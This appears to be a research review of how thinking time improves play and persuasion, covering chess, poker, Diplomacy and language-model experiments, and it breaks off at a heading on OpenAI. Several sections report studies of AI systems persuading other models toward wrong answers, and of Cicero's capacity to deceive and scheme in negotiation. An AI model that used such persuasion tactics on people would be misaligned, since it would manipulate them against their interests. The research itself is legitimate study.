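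Blass (2026) started a forum discussion, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, by saying that top chess programs now gain almost nothing from doubled speed. Another member replied that, if so, one could halve their time again and again without weakening them, which is plainly false. Both observations can hold if extra time helps a lot when programs have little of it and almost nothing when they already have plenty. H. G. Muller added that the gains must always level off eventually, since a program with enough time could solve the whole game and play perfectly.

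Blass also described how extra time could be useless when both programs have too little of it. Suppose a game's winner depends on a calculation that takes 24 hours. A program with two hours for all its moves then has no advantage over one with one hour, because neither can learn anything useful. Likewise, if extra thinking time makes no difference in a persuasion experiment, the persuader may have run out of useful things to work out, or it may not have begun to understand the person it is talking to.

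### Search in place of training

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Hex suits this kind of study because its rules are simple and its board size is adjustable. Another program, MoHex, also plays perfectly on boards this small, so Jones could measure how far each program was from perfect play.

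During training, a tenfold increase in computation added about 500 Elo points, or about 150 per doubling, until a program came close to perfection. Jones summarises this as a program winning about two-thirds of its games when it has twice its opponent's computation. The same odds arise if each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws holds the highest number two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that Hex may work in a similar way, with each player having a pool of strategies in proportion to its computation, but treats the match as a coincidence for now. The two-thirds rule gives about 120 points per doubling, which is also what Fruit gained in chess.

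Jones then took programs at different stages of training on the 9 × 9 board and varied only how much they searched during play, from 1 to 512 positions per move. More search helped substantially, but each program's rating followed an S-shaped curve, levelling off at both ends. By comparing programs of equal strength, Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. A program that needed to examine 480 positions per move could play equally well with about 32 after ten times the training.

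The rate at which search could replace training surprised Jones, who had expected a given improvement to take much less computation during play than in training. Search has to improve only the current move, while training has to prepare the program for every position it might face. But a program is trained once and has to search on every move, so longer searches might be better for a system that plays a few important games, and more training for one that plays millions.

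It is unclear how far the exchange rate applies outside Hex. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but those are also small board games in which both players see everything.

### Hidden cards and human opponents

A poker player doesn't know the opponents' cards, so the search methods used in chess don't work in poker. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain the difficulty with a coin game. Anna sees how a coin lands, but Ben doesn't. She can sell the coin, which on average earns her 50 cents if it landed heads and costs her 50 cents if it landed tails. Or she can make Ben guess how it landed, losing a dollar if he is right and winning one if he is wrong.

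If Ben always guesses heads, Anna sells when the coin shows heads, makes him guess when it shows tails, and averages 75 cents. Ben does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time, which brings her average down to zero. If the sale prices for heads and tails were swapped, he should guess heads three-quarters of the time. How often he should guess heads depends on what Anna could have gotten by selling, so he can't work it out from the guessing part alone. In poker, the right response to a large bet similarly depends on what the opponent would have done with other cards.

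Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus dealt with this in two stages. Before the match, it computed a rough strategy for a simplified version of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only some bet sizes. During play, from the third of the four betting rounds onwards, it computed a finer strategy for the current situation, constrained to fit the rough one, and did so again after every later bet by the opponent. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) calls this repeated solving during play the key breakthrough behind Libratus, but says that solving earlier rounds in the same way would have taken too much computation.

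Earlier programs rounded an unexpected bet to the nearest one they had prepared for, so that $101 counted as $100. A program can instead do a fresh calculation after each unexpected bet. Brown and Sandholm compared the two methods in a smaller poker game by calculating how much a perfect opponent could win against each. The opponent could win 1.465 big blinds per hand against the standard rounding method and 0.119 against fresh calculation (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet).

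Brown, who now works at OpenAI, often uses poker to argue for giving AI systems more time to think. In a TED AI talk transcribed by VoiceTube, he said that letting a poker model think for 20 seconds in a hand improved its play as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. In his Stanford lecture slides (Brown 2026, *RL for LLMs*), he traces the comparison to the 2017 paper.

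The paper's figures show roughly where Brown's estimate could come from. In another simplified poker game, Brown and Sandholm sorted hands into 200, 2,000 or 20,000 groups. Going from 200 groups to 20,000 about halved what a perfect opponent could win, from 685 to 346 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Starting with only 200 groups but solving during play reduced it to 113. If each further tenfold refinement cut the loss by the same proportion, a stored strategy would have to be nearly 200,000 times finer than the coarsest one to match that result. This is the same order of magnitude as Brown's estimate, but the experiment covered only the first hundredfold refinement. The estimate also compares thinking with no thinking, so it doesn't show what a further 20 seconds would add.

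The matches against people are consistent with the estimate but don't test it directly. In 2015, an earlier program called Claudico spent about ten milliseconds on each decision and lost to four professionals by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. In 2017, Libratus beat four top professionals by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. But Brown and his colleagues had redesigned the program from the ground up between the two matches, so search can't account for all of the improvement.

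Pluribus extended the approach to six players. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) consider the most important improvement to be a search that looks only a few moves ahead, which they think reduced the computation needed by at least five orders of magnitude. Facebook AI (2019), which helped develop the program, explains that this search can't give a fixed value to each position where it stops, because opponents may change their strategy from there on. Pluribus therefore allows for every player continuing in one of four ways: with the precomputed strategy, or with versions of it that fold, call or raise more often.

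Each of Pluribus's searches took between 1 and 33 seconds. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals, it won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. The standard error was 2.5, so its real advantage might be close to zero or twice as large. The professionals could take as long as they liked, but the organisers asked them to play four tables at once, so they may not have given each decision their full attention. Brown and Sandholm didn't measure how much each improvement contributed against people, because poker involves so much luck that the tests would have cost too much.

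Pluribus bluffed without adapting to its opponents. It worked out how it would play every hand it could be holding, so that its bets revealed little about its cards, and then played the hand it had. The professional Darren Elias said that people try to vary their play in the same way, but that most can't do it consistently. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfectly balanced strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. There is no such guarantee with six players, but Pluribus's strategy still worked. At least in poker, deeper calculation can beat skilled people without any knowledge of them as individuals.

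The program also had advantages that a persuader would lack. The rules of poker define every legal bet, and the chips show who won. Pluribus could practise against copies of itself because a copy follows the same rules and has the same goal as a human player. Someone trying to win over a voter has no complete list of what the voter might say, and may never learn whether the conversation changed the person's vote. Searching longer with a poor model of the voter could even make the plan worse, as extra steps of reasoning did in the guessing game.

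### Planning and talking in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private before each turn, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. A player who calculates well but can't find allies will usually struggle.

A Diplomacy program needs a reasonable model of people. In Imbue's interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown compares two models of a human driver. One is right 99 per cent of the time but otherwise predicts that the driver will go off a bridge. The other is right 98 per cent of the time but sometimes predicts the wrong indicator light. Brown prefers the second because its mistakes are ones a person might make.

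*Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Anton Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta, describes their Diplomacy program, Cicero. Its planner predicts everyone's moves from the board and the conversation so far, then looks for better moves for Cicero without straying too far from how people play. This produces intended moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. A language model trained on human games writes a message to match those intentions, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical or would damage the plan. When the other player answers, Cicero updates its predictions and plans again.

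Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It averaged about 26 per cent of the points per game, compared with about 12 per cent for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. The games didn't vary Cicero's thinking time, and they tested only the complete system, so we can't tell from them how much of its success came from planning rather than talking.

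Other evidence suggests that success came mostly from planning. Bakhtin and colleagues also built Diplodocus, which plays Diplomacy without messages. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of it had higher average scores than all other participants who played more than two games. Excellent planning was thus enough to beat most people when nobody could talk, but we can't tell from this how it would do against people who could.

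In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people and compared what the players wrote with what they then did. Cicero consistently outplayed the people, but its ability to deceive and persuade them was limited, and the researchers concluded that it relied on strategy to win. The podcast No Priors had earlier credited Cicero with more social skill, introducing it as a bot that could lie, scheme and build trust.

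Good planning may also have made Cicero's messages more effective, since a proposal that helps both sides needs little persuasion. But Cicero's language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. A current model with the same planner might negotiate far better.

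## Human players with more or less time on the clock

People play chess at very different speeds, so it is a good way to study how much they gain from thinking longer. In classical chess, each player typically has about two and a half hours for the first 60 moves. Rapid games often allow about 25 minutes for the same number of moves, and blitz games about five.

To measure how much worse people play chess when they have less time, researchers use chess programs far stronger than any human as an outside standard. Game results alone can't show this, because both players in a blitz game are short of time and a blitz rating only compares someone with other people playing blitz.

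### The same game at three speeds

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, developed a way to rate players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. A program evaluates the possible moves in each position. A statistical model then compares the player's choices with the program's and estimates the Elo rating of players who usually play at that quality.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, later applied the method to fast chess. In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, Regan (2025) estimates that people play rapid chess 240 rating points worse than classical chess and blitz 575 points worse, each give or take about 25 points. A master rated 2200 would play blitz about as well as a good club player plays classical chess. The last column of the table is calculated from Regan's figures.

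| Change of format | Minutes for 60 moves | Doublings of time | Elo gained | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz to rapid | 5 to 25 | 2.3 | 335 | 144 |
| Rapid to classical | 25 to 150 | 2.6 | 240 | 93 |
| Blitz to classical | 5 to 150 | 4.9 | 575 | 117 |

Time on the clock seems to matter more for people than for programs. In a curve that one hobbyist posted in *Doubling of time control*, a slightly larger cut in time lowered an engine's rating by only about 320 points.

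Each doubling of thinking time also seems to add less when players already have plenty of time, but the size of the decline is uncertain. Regan's earlier blog post, *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018), gave a preliminary estimate of 280 to 290 points for the same rapid format. With that figure, the gains per doubling would be about 125 and 110 points, which is only a small decline.

Some players lose much less strength than average when they have less time. Magnus Carlsen won the 2018 world championship in three rapid games, and Regan rated his moves in them at 2945, above his classical rating. But the margin of error was 190 points, and Regan acknowledged in the comments that a winner's figures often look inflated when the opponent collapses.

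Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst had reached a similar result in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* (2003). They used a chess program to count blunders in hundreds of games by the same 23 grandmasters. The grandmasters made substantially more blunders in rapid games than in classical ones, and the blunders were larger. They played rapid games about as well blindfold as they did when they could see the board, so having less time seems to have hurt their play more than not seeing the pieces.

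Time pressure also affects play within a game. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2016) found that players in three-minute games blundered less when they had more seconds left. For players rated 2000 to 2200 at a 2024 senior championship, Regan rated their moves at 2175 overall, but at 1540 (±280) when they had three minutes or less left.

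Players may run short of time because the game has been difficult, so harder positions may explain some of that decline. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) controls for this by keeping the positions fixed. Its model imitates human play, including how people respond to the clock. On 183,426 positions in which real players had been in time trouble, the model blundered about as often as they had. When the model was given ample time in the same positions, its blunder rate fell to 9.0 per cent. This is a prediction of what people would have done, but it supports the view that time pressure itself causes many of the mistakes.

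### Why long thoughts often end in bad moves

Move-by-move records seem to show the opposite. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) found that professionals' faster moves were better on average, even after allowing for time pressure and for how difficult the position was for a chess program. The news site Silicon Canals reports that the sample included more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 games, and that the pattern was the same in classical, rapid and blitz chess.

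An earlier version, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022), gives effect sizes for 80,359 moves from 1,592 classical games. All the players were rated at least 2500, and the researchers left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often know by heart. They compared moves by the same player in the same game, so differences in skill can't explain the result. For each extra minute spent on a move, the chance of choosing the program's top-ranked move was 2.3 percentage points lower, or 1.6 points lower after adjusting for difficulty and time pressure.

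Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* treats the finding as cause and effect, which doesn't follow. Players choose how long to think, and they think longer when they can't find a good move. Suppose extra thought helps in both easy and hard positions, and a player faces 100 of each. The player spends one minute on 90 of the easy positions and 10 of the hard ones, and five minutes on the rest. The five-minute moves could still be worse on average, because 90 of those 100 positions were hard.

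| | Correct after 1 minute | Correct after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy positions | 80% | 85% |
| Hard positions | 30% | 45% |
| Moves the player actually makes | 75% | 49% |

The moves that the player spent five minutes on have a much worse record than the fast ones, although the player would have done even worse on them with less thought. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because the player makes slow moves in different positions than fast ones.

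Sunde and colleagues tried to adjust for difficulty by counting how many positions Stockfish had to search and measuring how far its best move was ahead of its second-best. But a position that is simple for Stockfish may still be hard for a particular grandmaster, and the researchers think decision time reflects how hard the position seems to the player. They explain the result with a model in which a player gathers uncertain evidence about the candidate moves until one looks good enough. If the evidence is clear, the player stops early and is usually right. A player with unclear evidence thinks for longer and is still more likely to be wrong, even though each extra minute provides some information.

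Their figures also give weak evidence that time helps. Among moves that took equally long, those made with ten more minutes left on the clock were about 0.6 percentage points more likely to be the best move available.

Regan's data show how misleading a raw comparison of quick and slow moves can be. At a 2024 world championship for young children, the under-eight players' moves had an overall rating of 1525. Moves that took them ten seconds or less were rated 2860, about the level of a world champion, while those that took five to ten minutes were rated 650. Speed can't explain this difference, because blitz forces people to play at about ten seconds a move, and the quality of their moves falls by hundreds of rating points.

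The same problem arises in any study where the thinker decides when to stop, including studies of language models that reason for longer about harder questions. Researchers can measure what the extra thinking adds only if someone other than the thinker sets the thinking time.

### Whether people think longer where it pays

Players who spend more time on hard positions may be using that time well. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this with about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. For each position, they compared the move the chess engine Stockfish picks after a very shallow search with the move it picks after a much deeper one. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in winning chances between the two moves, which is zero if both searches pick the same move.

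Players spent longer on moves where thinking helped more, at all 11 game speeds studied. In ten-minute games, moves took about 6.7 seconds longer on average when thinking could raise the chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it couldn't raise the chance at all. The pattern was somewhat stronger among better players. But within a single player's game, the correlation between thinking time and benefit was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so people often spend time where a program would gain nothing from it.

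Some of that is unavoidable, because players can't know whether thinking will change their minds until they have done it. A measure based on the uncertainty of the first impression predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit of thinking did. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) similarly found that in blitz games between strong players, the players thought longer when the two best moves were close in value.

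Russek and colleagues' results fit well with those of Sunde and colleagues. People move quickly when their first idea is good enough and slow down when it might not be, and the slow moves go wrong more often because those positions are harder. This also means extra time isn't equally useful on every move. A player with ten times as long would probably spend most of it on a few moves. NDpatzer reports in *Science of Chess* that Hikaru Nakamura spent almost 68 minutes on one move at the 2026 Candidates Tournament.

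### What survives at speed

The strongest classical players are usually also the strongest at blitz. Bruce Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, analysed three samples of blitz tournaments in which players had less than 5 per cent of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variance in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9.

Burns's result is consistent with Regan's 575-point loss, because Burns measured differences between players and Regan measured how much everyone's play declines. If a 2600 player and a 2200 player both lose 575 points, they play much worse but remain 400 points apart.

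Pattern recognition is the usual explanation for the skill that players keep when they have less time. William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973 that experienced players remember large numbers of "chunks", groups of pieces that often occur together, along with the moves that tend to suit them. A good move can therefore come to mind before the player has calculated anything. Years of study and practice make this possible, much as training allows AlphaGo Zero to suggest strong moves without any search.

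Fernand Gobet and Simon tested the idea in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) using games in which Kasparov, then world champion, played about half a dozen grandmasters at once. He had far less time for each move than in a tournament, but he played only slightly worse. If he had about a sixth of the usual time per board, Regan's averages would predict a loss of about 240 points. Like Carlsen, Kasparov may have been exceptional, so his results are weak evidence about other people.

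Chabris and Hearst thought their blunder counts showed that calculation matters more than Chase and Simon had supposed. Gobet (2003), in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that the results could also support the view that recognition is important. If players recognise fewer useful patterns when they hurry, the strength they lose may not all come from reduced calculation.

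Other studies suggest that experts do benefit from slow thinking. Frenk van Harreveld, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Han van der Maas (2007, discussed on a Go forum in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Skill*) found that ratings predicted results less well as games got faster, and concluded that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave players tactical problems with a clear best move and compared each player's initial preferred move with their final choice. Experts and weaker players both chose significantly better moves after deliberating, on both easy and hard problems.

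Thinking time can still make up for only part of a difference in skill. On Regan's scale, a bright beginner is at about 1000 and a world championship contender at 2800. Thirty times as much thinking time adds 575 points, less than a third of that gap. Even if every further doubling added 93 points, the beginner would need more than half a million times as long to close the gap. Nobody has tested anything like this, and a beginner who doesn't know what to look for would probably stop improving much sooner. A fast mind would therefore gain a lot from relevant experience, which it might acquire quickly if it could practise at its own speed.

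### Kasparov against the World

A side can also get more thinking done by adding people. In 1999, Kasparov played a game over the internet against the World Team, which was open to anyone. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined, and the team had a day for each move. Four young players recommended moves, participants discussed them on a public forum, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He later said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

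The game shows that a crowd of players, nearly all far weaker than the champion, could give him serious trouble. It doesn't show how much of this came from the number of people, because the team also had expert advisers, chess programs and far more time than in a normal game. Kasparov had the extra time too, and he has admitted reading the team's forum, which let him see much of its analysis.

The result is even weaker evidence of the crowd's strength. A player rated 400 points below Kasparov would expect to score about 0.09 per game against him, so a loss would be normal, but an equally strong player would also lose a fair share of games. Rating the crowd's moves with Regan's method would be more informative, though with so few moves the margin of error would probably be around 200 points.

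How the team worked is a better clue to what parallel thinking can do. Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, suggested a new idea on the tenth move. She and her helpers collected the forum's analysis in a growing tree of variations, so people could continue where others had stopped. Voters followed her advice for most of the game. Toward the end, one of her recommendations arrived too late for the vote, and the team chose a weaker move.

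Krush's tree turned some of the participants' separate efforts into longer chains of reasoning, while voting alone would only have added opinions. To find out how much the longer chains helped, researchers would need many games in which they varied the size of the crowd and whether its members could build on each other's work.

### An opponent with equal skill and more time

The blitz and classical figures allow a rough estimate of the value of speed alone. Suppose a player faces an equally skilled opponent who thinks 30 times faster. In a five-minute blitz game, the opponent would have the equivalent of a full classical game's thinking time. A 575-point lead would give the opponent an expected score of 0.96.

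In a classical game, the same opponent would have the equivalent of 75 hours. If each doubling beyond the usual time still added 93 points, the lead would be about 460 points and the expected score 0.93. If the gains kept shrinking at the rate in the table above, by about a sixth per doubling, the lead would be about 240 points and the expected score 0.80. These estimates are extrapolated from three average speeds and treat a difference in move quality as an ordinary difference in rating. Even so, speed would probably help more in the blitz game, where the slower player is shortest of time.

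The person could cancel the advantage if they had 30 times as long to think and could concentrate for that long. That would be hard over a whole game but is often possible for one important decision. A caller who demands an answer within five minutes should therefore gain more from thinking quickly than one who gives the other person until the next day, if extra thought improves people's judgement of an offer as it improves their chess.

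## Language models given larger thinking budgets, tested on other models

Researchers can vary a language model's thinking budget while keeping the questions the same, which avoids the selection problem in records of human chess. They often use other models as the audience because models are cheap and always available. But longer messages tend to persuade models more, and people may not share this bias, so success with a model audience is weak evidence of success with people.

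### Changing the budget and nothing else

A fair test changes the thinking budget while keeping the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, fixed. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in three ways in *Entertain, then Cancel*. Some models have a switch for thinking. In Qwen3, a family of open models, turning it off puts an empty block where the reasoning would go. Researchers can also let a model reason for a set number of tokens, then close the block and make it answer. Other models only offer effort levels, such as low and high.

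A larger budget doesn't guarantee more thought, because the model may stop early. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that raising the effort level barely changed how much two models wrote on arithmetic problems. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 1.0 point lower at high effort, which could easily be chance. It used only 12 per cent more tokens, about a sixth of a doubling, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a full doubling.

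### The gain on problems with checkable answers

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap reasoning model, on 60 competition mathematics problems.

| Method | Problems solved | Accuracy | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer once | 46 | 76.7% | $0.05 |
| Answer, criticise the answer, revise it | 48 | 80.0% | $0.10 |
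| Write three answers, then choose one | 52 | 86.7% | $0.18 |

Revising an answer adds serial thinking, and choosing among separate answers adds parallel thinking. Both gains came on top of a first answer that could already include more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning. A gain of two problems out of 60 could be luck. With the three-answer method, the other four cheap models' scores changed by between −1.7 and +5.0 points. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved 95 per cent of the problems at the first attempt for about $0.10 each. As in human chess, extra thinking made up for only part of a difference in skill.

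The results were worse where the model had trouble recognising a good answer. In programming, the five cheap models submitted 376 correct programs out of 500 when they read three candidates and picked one. Some failures happened because the model didn't return a usable choice. Taking the candidate that passed the most public test cases would have given 453 correct programs. On tasks that involved operating apps, stopping every two steps to review progress lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 49 to 34 per cent.

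Yang and colleagues give a formula for when revision helps. If a model's first answers are right with probability *p*, and revision repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones but spoils a share *d* of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*.

If revision corrects 20 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of right ones, a model that starts at 60 per cent accuracy gains 5 percentage points, one that starts at 80 per cent gains nothing, and one that starts at 90 per cent loses 2.5. More thinking can therefore reduce accuracy where first impressions are usually right, which may be common in everyday conversation.

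### Persuaders that think before they write

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether thinking makes a model more persuasive, by having seven models try to persuade each other in pairs. In the main test, the persuadee first answered a multiple-choice exam question correctly, and the persuader then sent it a message defending a particular wrong answer. The persuasion rate is the share of cases in which the persuadee switched to that answer.

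Three of the models could run with thinking on or off. When the persuadee saw only the finished message, turning thinking on lowered the persuader's success rate by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, but raised it by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-7B. The effects on questions of opinion were inconsistent too.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that thinking introduced conflicting points into the messages. That makes sense, because the persuaders had to defend something false, and thinking about an exam question tends to lead to the right answer. A persuader with a good case might benefit more from thinking. The test also involved only a single message, so the persuaders couldn't plan around a reply.

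When the persuadee could also read the persuader's reasoning, the persuasion rate rose by 21 points on average. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues had Hunyuan-7B persuade another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and replaced Hunyuan's reasoning with other material. The replacement was exactly as long as the original, except when it was another model's reasoning.

| What came with the message | Persuasion rate |
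|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated over and over | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless padding increased persuasion about four-fifths as much as real reasoning did, and repeating the conclusion increased it more than reasoning did. The persuasion rate rose from 47.0 per cent with 20 tokens of padding to 67.8 per cent with 1,000, or nearly four percentage points each time the length doubled. Content still had some effect, since a message was less convincing with another model's reasoning, which may have contradicted it, than with no reasoning.

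This detailed test covers only one pair of small models, but it shows that results from a model audience can be very misleading. A person seems very unlikely to find a message more convincing because it has several hundred blank or random tokens attached. People may take a long argument as a sign of knowledge, but they may also stop reading. Experiments in which people rate persuasive texts or report their own attitudes are a better guide to how length affects people.

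Zhao and colleagues found that thinking had a more consistent effect on persuadees than on persuaders. Persuadees with thinking switched on gave in less often, by 3.4 points when they saw only the persuader's message and by 10.4 points when they also saw its reasoning. They had known the right answer before the conversation, so thinking may simply have led them back to it. But thinking also helped persuadees resist on a matter of opinion. On a five-point scale, Hunyuan-7B moved 87 per cent of the way to the persuader's position without thinking and 53 per cent with thinking.

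So if both sides think for longer, the persuadee may gain more than the persuader. That could matter when an AI assistant reads messages on someone's behalf, because the assistant can think as fast as the system that wrote them.

### Mind-reading and implied meaning

One reason thinking might not help persuaders is that it doesn't always help models understand people. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. In the hardest, HiToM, models read stories in which characters move objects and deceive each other, then answer questions with up to four layers of belief, such as where Clara thinks David thinks the ball is.

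OpenAI's o3 got 84 per cent of the HiToM questions right at its lowest effort level and 69 per cent at its highest. Qwen3-8B got 56 per cent without thinking, 48 per cent when it could think freely and 71 per cent when its thinking was capped at 1,500 tokens. On ToMATO, an easier test that uses conversations, effort level made almost no difference for OpenAI's models.

A limit on response length may explain some of the decline. Gong and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens wherever they could. On HiToM, the wrong responses of another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so many of them may have hit the limit before reaching an answer. If so, stopping the thinking earlier would help partly because it leaves room for the answer.

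Even so, thinking changed which questions a model could answer. On the HiToM questions with four layers, Qwen3-32B solved 107 with thinking and 97 without, but only 58 both ways. A system that always made the right choice between thinking and not thinking would have solved 146. Choosing when to stop and answer may therefore help more than a larger budget.

Kou and colleagues found a similar pattern with implied meaning. Someone who says "some students passed" usually means that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if they all had. Full-length thinking made 30 of 40 open models read "some" or "or" more literally. GPT-5 took "some" to mean "not all" 21 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort.

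The amount of thinking also mattered. With 128 tokens of thought, Qwen3-8B chose the "not all" reading 37 points more often than with none. With 512 tokens the gain was only 5 points, and with 1,024 the model chose it 22 points less often than without thinking. When Kou and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at different stages and asked for an answer, models typically accepted the everyday meaning early on and rejected it later.

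A persuader that made this mistake might miss the objection in "I agree with some of that." But longer thinking helped Qwen3-8B with meanings that depend on context. It was 11 points more accurate on figures of speech and 18 points more accurate on one set of indirect answers, such as replying to an invitation by mentioning an early start the next day. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were exceptions to the literal trend. Both moved towards the everyday reading of "some" when they thought, although Sonnet's result reversed when the question had three possible answers instead of two.

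### Jokes and the limits of longer reasoning

Explaining a joke also requires seeing what someone left unsaid. In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain about 300 cartoon captions. In one cartoon, a politician tells a crowd of forest animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." A good explanation must mention that people call dishonest politicians weasels. Another model graded the explanations and agreed with human experts 92 per cent of the time.

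A thinking budget of 1,024 tokens raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 80.4 to 83.6 per cent, but larger budgets lowered it. OpenAI's reasoning models and Qwen Plus generally improved with larger budgets. Most of the reasoning was much shorter than the budget allowed. Qwen Plus, for instance, rarely used more than 400 tokens of a 2,000-token budget. Claude's decline is puzzling because most of its reasoning also ended well before the limit.

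Models may differ in how long they can reason without going wrong. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared short and long attempts at hard mathematics and science questions. Qwen3-32B was right in 45 per cent of its long attempts and 22 per cent of its short ones, while DeepSeek-R1 was right less often in long attempts (48 per cent) than in short ones (61 per cent). Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to training methods. However, the models determined the length of each attempt, so DeepSeek-R1 may have reasoned for longer because it was already struggling to find the answer.

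The benefit of more thinking also depends on the kind of task. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), a small open model gathered evidence and then drew a conclusion. At high effort, it spent far more tokens on each round of gathering than on the conclusion, but losses from poor gathering fell by only 3.0 percentage points, while losses from poor conclusions fell by 10.9. A persuader might likewise gain more from thinking about what someone has said than about what to ask next.

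A model can also do better by thinking about the right things. In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) guided a small model, Qwen3-8B, step by step through a persuadee's likely desires and beliefs and gave it knowledge from similar conversations. With both kinds of help, it beat GPT-5 by 23 per cent at predicting the persuadee's beliefs. This result does not measure the effect of a larger thinking budget, but it fits the guessing game, where a good model of the other players helped more than extra steps of reasoning.

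### Persuasion over several rounds

A persuader who gets a reply can learn from it and change tactics, so thinking may help more in a conversation than in a single message. Cheng and You (2025) looked for this effect in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, using the theory of Bayesian persuasion. In this theory, a sender decides what evidence to reveal, and a perfectly rational receiver updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.

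Suppose a customer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a gadget works and will buy it if the chance is at least 50 per cent. A seller who always reveals the truth makes a sale 30 per cent of the time. The seller can do better by committing in advance to a lenient test that every working gadget passes, along with three in seven of the faulty ones. A gadget then passes with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

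Half of the gadgets that pass really do work, so the customer buys every time the result is a pass.

No other test can do better. The customer's beliefs after the test must average 30 per cent, and if they reached 50 per cent more than 60 per cent of the time, the average would exceed 30 per cent. Working out the best test takes some thought, but once the seller has found it, further thinking doesn't help. There is therefore a limit to how often evidence alone can persuade a perfectly rational audience. Real audiences make mistakes, which may let a clever persuader exceed that limit.

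In Cheng and You's experiment, a persuader tried to persuade Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on 475 claims about ordinary debate topics. They measured the model's support for each claim on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Persuader | Gain after one message | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

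DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, did best, and its lead over GPT-4o grew from 0.17 to 0.65 points. Cheng and You also found that stronger models varied their messages more as a conversation went on, which suggests they adapted. But these models differ in size and training as well as in how much they think. And because three rounds contain more text than one, the persuadee's length bias could explain part of the gain.

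Which model was being persuaded mattered at least as much. When DeepSeek-R1 tried to persuade Mistral-7B, it gained 1.48 points from one message and 1.81 over three rounds, so most of the gain came from the first message. Forty-five people read some of the conversations with Llama and generally found its changes of opinion reasonable, but no one tried to persuade these readers.

### OpenAI's con games

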